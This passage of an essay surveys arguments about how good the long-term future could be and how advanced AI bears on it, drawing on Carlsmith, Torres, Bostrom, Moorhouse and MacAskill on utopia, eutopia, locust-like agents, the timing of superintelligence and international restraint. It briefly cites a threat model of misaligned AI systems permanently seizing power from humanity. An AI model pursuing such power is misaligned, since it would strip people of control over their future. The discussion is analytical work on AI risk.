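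Carlsmith describes welfare as a lower bound on what is at stake, with anything else that matters adding to it. That holds only if those other things add value. A wiser civilisation might also discover that something it had been doing for centuries was terrible, and Carlsmith admits that people could reach the future and learn that they should never have aimed for it. He still thinks the approach is a good bet, because understanding something usually helps people deal with it. He says a rigorous case would need estimates of how likely various futures are and how good they would be.

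He also warns against assuming that a civilisation will be wise just because it avoids extinction. People who suspect that suffering can't be outweighed should take this warning especially seriously, because a foolish or cruel civilisation could create vast suffering long before it worked out the ethics. The appeal to wisdom makes the case for survival depend less on neutrality being false, but the case still requires a good chance that the survivors will become wise and act on what they learn.

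### The danger of a great prize

Carlsmith acknowledges that movements to build paradise have often ended in horror. He quotes the novelist Milan Kundera, who thought totalitarianism attracts people because it is also a dream of paradise, in which everyone lives in harmony. When some people get in the way, the rulers "build a little gulag on the side of Eden".

Six months after Carlsmith's essay, Émile Torres, who had earlier written a book defending longtermism, made a similar charge against longtermists. Torres's *Current Affairs* article, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), criticises Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and doesn't discuss Carlsmith. Torres objects to longtermists' arithmetic, such as Greaves and MacAskill's calculation that if 100 trillion lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is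 worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres asks what a political leader who believed this would refuse to do. Torres argues that if ends justify means, and the end is a future full of the ecstasy that Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes, no atrocity seems off limits. Torres notes that some longtermists accept moral limits on what people may do for the far future, but says that Bostrom has kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options.

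*Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's "Against Longtermism"* replies that Torres confuses longtermism with one technological form of utopianism. That may be a fair defence of longtermists who care about the future for other reasons, but it doesn't help Carlsmith much, because minds enhanced far beyond the human range are central to his picture of Utopia.

Carlsmith thinks nobody should try to build Utopia now, or even work out in detail what it would look like. He leaves that to "a species much wiser and safer than we are at present". He says our task is to protect the possibility of Utopia, which means living, loving and working in the present.

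This removes one of the causes of violence that Kundera describes. Rulers with a blueprint can single out the people who don't fit it, and Carlsmith offers no blueprint. His modesty about what anyone now understands is also a reason not to force a single vision on everyone. But people protecting an enormously valuable future can also come to see anyone who seems to put it at risk as an enemy. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could cause extinction, notes the worry that stakes this high could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian government.

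The model shows how easily that could happen. If N is 100 trillion lives and the other invented numbers stay the same, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth as much as 1.9 trillion lives in a repaired present, more than 200 times the number of people alive today. If morality consisted only of this sum, almost any crime that achieved the cut would be justified. The figure would still be a trillion with no chance of Utopia, so most of the danger in this example comes from the size of the future, which is also the focus of most of Torres's criticism.

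Protection is safe only if something besides the sum limits what the protectors may do. Moral rules against killing and oppression could do that, and so could doubt about anyone's ability to estimate such small changes in risk. Restraint also makes sense within the model, because a regime that seized power to prevent extinction could lower p or make a terrible future more likely. But this reason is weaker than a moral rule, because a sufficiently confident leader can always calculate that violence will do more good than harm this time.

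The distinction between protecting and building is clearest when the threat is extinction, which hardly anyone wants. It is less clear when the threat is a lasting future that falls short of Utopia. Suppose a peaceful society decided to keep human minds as they are permanently. Carlsmith's argument implies that it would give up most of what the future could hold, but many of its citizens would say they had chosen well. Stopping them to protect humanity's potential would impose one view of what that potential is.

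## What advanced AI changes

Carlsmith's claim that a profoundly good future is possible doesn't depend on AI or on reaching that future soon. But superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, could bring that future much closer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that such AI could cure all diseases, regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's and restore old people to youthful health. If physics also allows much better kinds of mind, as Carlsmith thinks, a superintelligence might work out how to build them within the lifetimes of people alive now.

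Advanced AI could also close off the possibility of utopia forever. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI describes how developers might deploy capable systems with the wrong goals, and how those systems might then permanently take power from humanity to pursue them. *Beyond Catastrophe* objects that the report details the route to disaster but says almost nothing about what a benevolent AI could achieve. That's true of the report, but Carlsmith had already written about the upside in his essay on utopia.

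### A wonderful future that misses most of the value

Even if superintelligence does what its builders want, the future may fall far short of the best one available. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published in August 2025. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5, and near-best, or a eutopia, if its value is above 0.9.

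Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They think it could still lose most of its potential value without its inhabitants noticing. It might stay around one star when it could have filled galaxies with happy lives. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose control of society to them. They might create blissful minds without friendship or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves. But if only bliss matters, insisting on friendship and knowledge would be a huge waste. AI makes these questions more urgent because it could start the settlement of space within years or decades, and the first settlers may end up controlling nearly everything humanity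 can ever reach.

They treat the value of the future as a product of factors to show how one error can do so much damage. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each independently takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one of them is 0.03.

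The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Averaging the five factors instead of multiplying them would give an expected value of 0.5. With twenty factors, the product would average less than one in a million, and nobody knows how many factors there are. The factors may not be independent, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better than chance on other questions. Multiplication does seem right for some goods, since a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression isn't nearly as good as the best life. So the model is a good illustration of how fragile value could be, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a value of 0.03.

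A critic of the essay points out that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Such a future might come about if, for example, humanity spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punished wrongdoers far too harshly. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. A better model would have to count bad things separately, and its average could be below zero. The critic concludes that some attempts to improve the future, such as giving humanity more power, could do harm. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) accepts that preventing vast suffering might be the top priority on some values, but mostly writes about making good futures better.

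### Why the target looks small on most moral views

In addition to using the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through several kinds of moral view and ask how wide a range of futures would be mostly great under each.

On an unbounded view, value has no upper limit, and in the version they find most plausible, it rises in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. If a few uses of matter produce far more value than the rest, a society would need to find those uses as well as fill the other galaxies. Their evidence for this resembles Carlsmith's. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience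 at least twice as intense as the next.

Carlsmith's argument is a reason for worry as well as hope, because the better the best lives are than ordinary good ones, the more humanity loses by settling for ordinary ones.

A ceiling on value may make the target easier to hit, since a civilisation could get close to the ceiling without using every galaxy, but this depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost straight over such a short stretch, so in practice the view works like one without a ceiling.

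Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and that one star system of happy people gets more than halfway to it. Suppose too that good and bad things count separately, with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. A civilisation spread over the 10²² stars within reach could come very close to the ceiling. But if one part in 10²² of it were bad, the equivalent of one star system of misery, the bad would get more than halfway to the floor, and the total would be less than half the ceiling.

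The target becomes large if bad things cancel good ones before the ceiling applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them is no better than extinction, but adding a single happy star system could make it mostly great. That is strange, but by their own account, the unbounded view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to accept has a reason to keep the view that makes the target large.

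The choice remains unsettled for someone unsure which view is right, because the views have no common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a riskier one. The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The riskier option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Depending on how the views are compared, the riskier option can be far worse than extinction or much better than the safe option.

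A near-best future is also a stricter standard than Carlsmith's Utopia, which only has to be profoundly good. A single galaxy full of lives far better than any human has known would meet his standard, but would achieve almost none of the available value on a view that sets no upper limit on value. So Moorhouse and MacAskill could be right that a near-best future is hard to reach, even if Carlsmith's Utopia is fairly likely.

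### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill uses the claim to compare two ways of improving the future. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. Multiplying the two gives the overall expected value, just as the earlier formula for the stakes multiplied likelihood by quality.

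MacAskill thinks the chance of survival is above 80% and flourishing is below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future has an expected value of 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making flourishing perfect would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The table adds his two more extreme cases.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
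|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

In the first case, raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible value would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. But the ratio of 36 depends on that low estimate of flourishing, and would fall to 4 if survivors could expect 50%.

The comparison also measures only how much there is to gain. MacAskill thinks it is unclear how easily anyone could improve flourishing. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly comparable priority. The critic of the product model doubts that people can predict how their actions will affect a world with superintelligence. For instance, a space treaty written now might be worse than one that superintelligence could help write later.

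### Whether people would aim at it

People may well hit a small target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill use this comparison to ask whether future people might likewise work out what is best and aim for it.

They doubt that most people would. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people may prefer advisers who help them get what they already want, as politicians do now. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had met their own needs. The evidence for this is weak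 so far, since billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn each year at a 5% return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people with different values. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want. The bargain fails if two groups each want all the galaxies for different purposes. Threats could ruin it too, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. And if only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone who would bargain for the correct moral view.

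MacAskill had earlier estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after a deeper analysis he settled on 5–10%, so he still expects humanity to miss most of the value.

### Whether good values can compete

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether goodness could still lose out in competition even if people agreed on good values and engineers learned how to make AI pursue them. He thinks that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI in the long run, but that human values might do better, because AIs could work to promote them, much as a guard you hire to protect your children does work directed by your values.

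Some competition is bad for everyone involved. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so both gain if they can agree to stop. Carlsmith is optimistic about solving many such problems. He worries more about "locusts", his term for agents that want growth for its own sake. An AI that wants galaxies to turn into paperclips has a reason to agree not to waste them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and it would gain nothing from a truce because it wants to burn resources.

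Good values can be a handicap in more familiar ways. People may lose to less constrained rivals because they refuse to lie, have vulnerable humans to protect, or stop to ask whether their strategy causes suffering.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over such competition, perhaps including a ban on creating locust-like agents. This frightens him, because whoever enforced the ban could become a tyrant or end learning and growth. He also isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would probably need to be highly intelligent and may be conscious. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

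How much is at stake depends partly on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would, since attackers would have to cross vast distances, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That estimate is one person's guess and covers only one danger. The same commenter thought it about 40% likely that some agent could set off vacuum decay, a physical process that could destroy everything. If so, even a weak agent might threaten the rest.

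### How fast to go

If superintelligence could either bring about Utopia or prevent it, how fast people build it matters a great deal. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, and mostly favours much shorter delays.

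Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, and x is the risk that launching kills everyone, then launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

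One critic notes that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

In practice there is a third option, which is to wait while AI becomes safer. Bostrom's basic timing model implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

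(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is a little over nine years, and the risk at launch is still about 19%.

Someone who counts future generations should be far more patient. If we replace the death rate with a 0.1% yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation, and assume that safe superintelligence would remove that chance, the best wait is about 38 years and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Neither figure is realistic, because safety research won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a capable system exists and then slow down. In many of his later scenarios it's therefore best to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching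 that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

The better life would be after advanced AI is launched, the shorter the best delay before launching it, but Bostrom finds that this effect soon levels off. Once life after launch is far better than life now, it hardly matters whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 times better, because the main concern is reaching it at all. So the quality of life in Carlsmith's Utopia isn't much of a reason to hurry.

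The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, the control apparatus could turn totalitarian, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

Carlsmith responds to Bostrom in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He grants that delay leads to deaths and leaves civilisation exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but he calls ignoring future people a "morally glaring omission". About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year's delay must cut the risk from AI by somewhere between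 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thinks delay would quite easily achieve this for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. For the same reason, he disagrees with people who would continue a pause until safety is nearly proven.

Carlsmith most wants humanity to have the option of slowing down, which he calls "building the brakes". A developer can slow down alone, but it will fall behind if it waits longer than its lead lasts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

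Carlsmith thinks there is hope for cooperation between rival countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race. If the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have a strong reason to go slowly too.

An agreement would still be hard to enforce. Governments can keep track of advanced chips because only a few companies can make them, but better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current performance in a little over two years. He thinks international limits might hold for a few years, but is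 much less confident that they would hold for decades.

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can stop a company from building dangerous AI without having any AI of its own. Countries have no neutral regulator above them, so enforcement might fall to one dominant government, or to a single international project that also controls the most powerful AI. Racing could also concentrate power, and Carlsmith thinks extra time might help societies prepare safeguards against that.

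Concentrated power threatens freedom today, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to make the best futures less likely as well. In MacAskill's first case, a slowdown raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% but cuts flourishing from 10% to 8%, which lowers the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.072.
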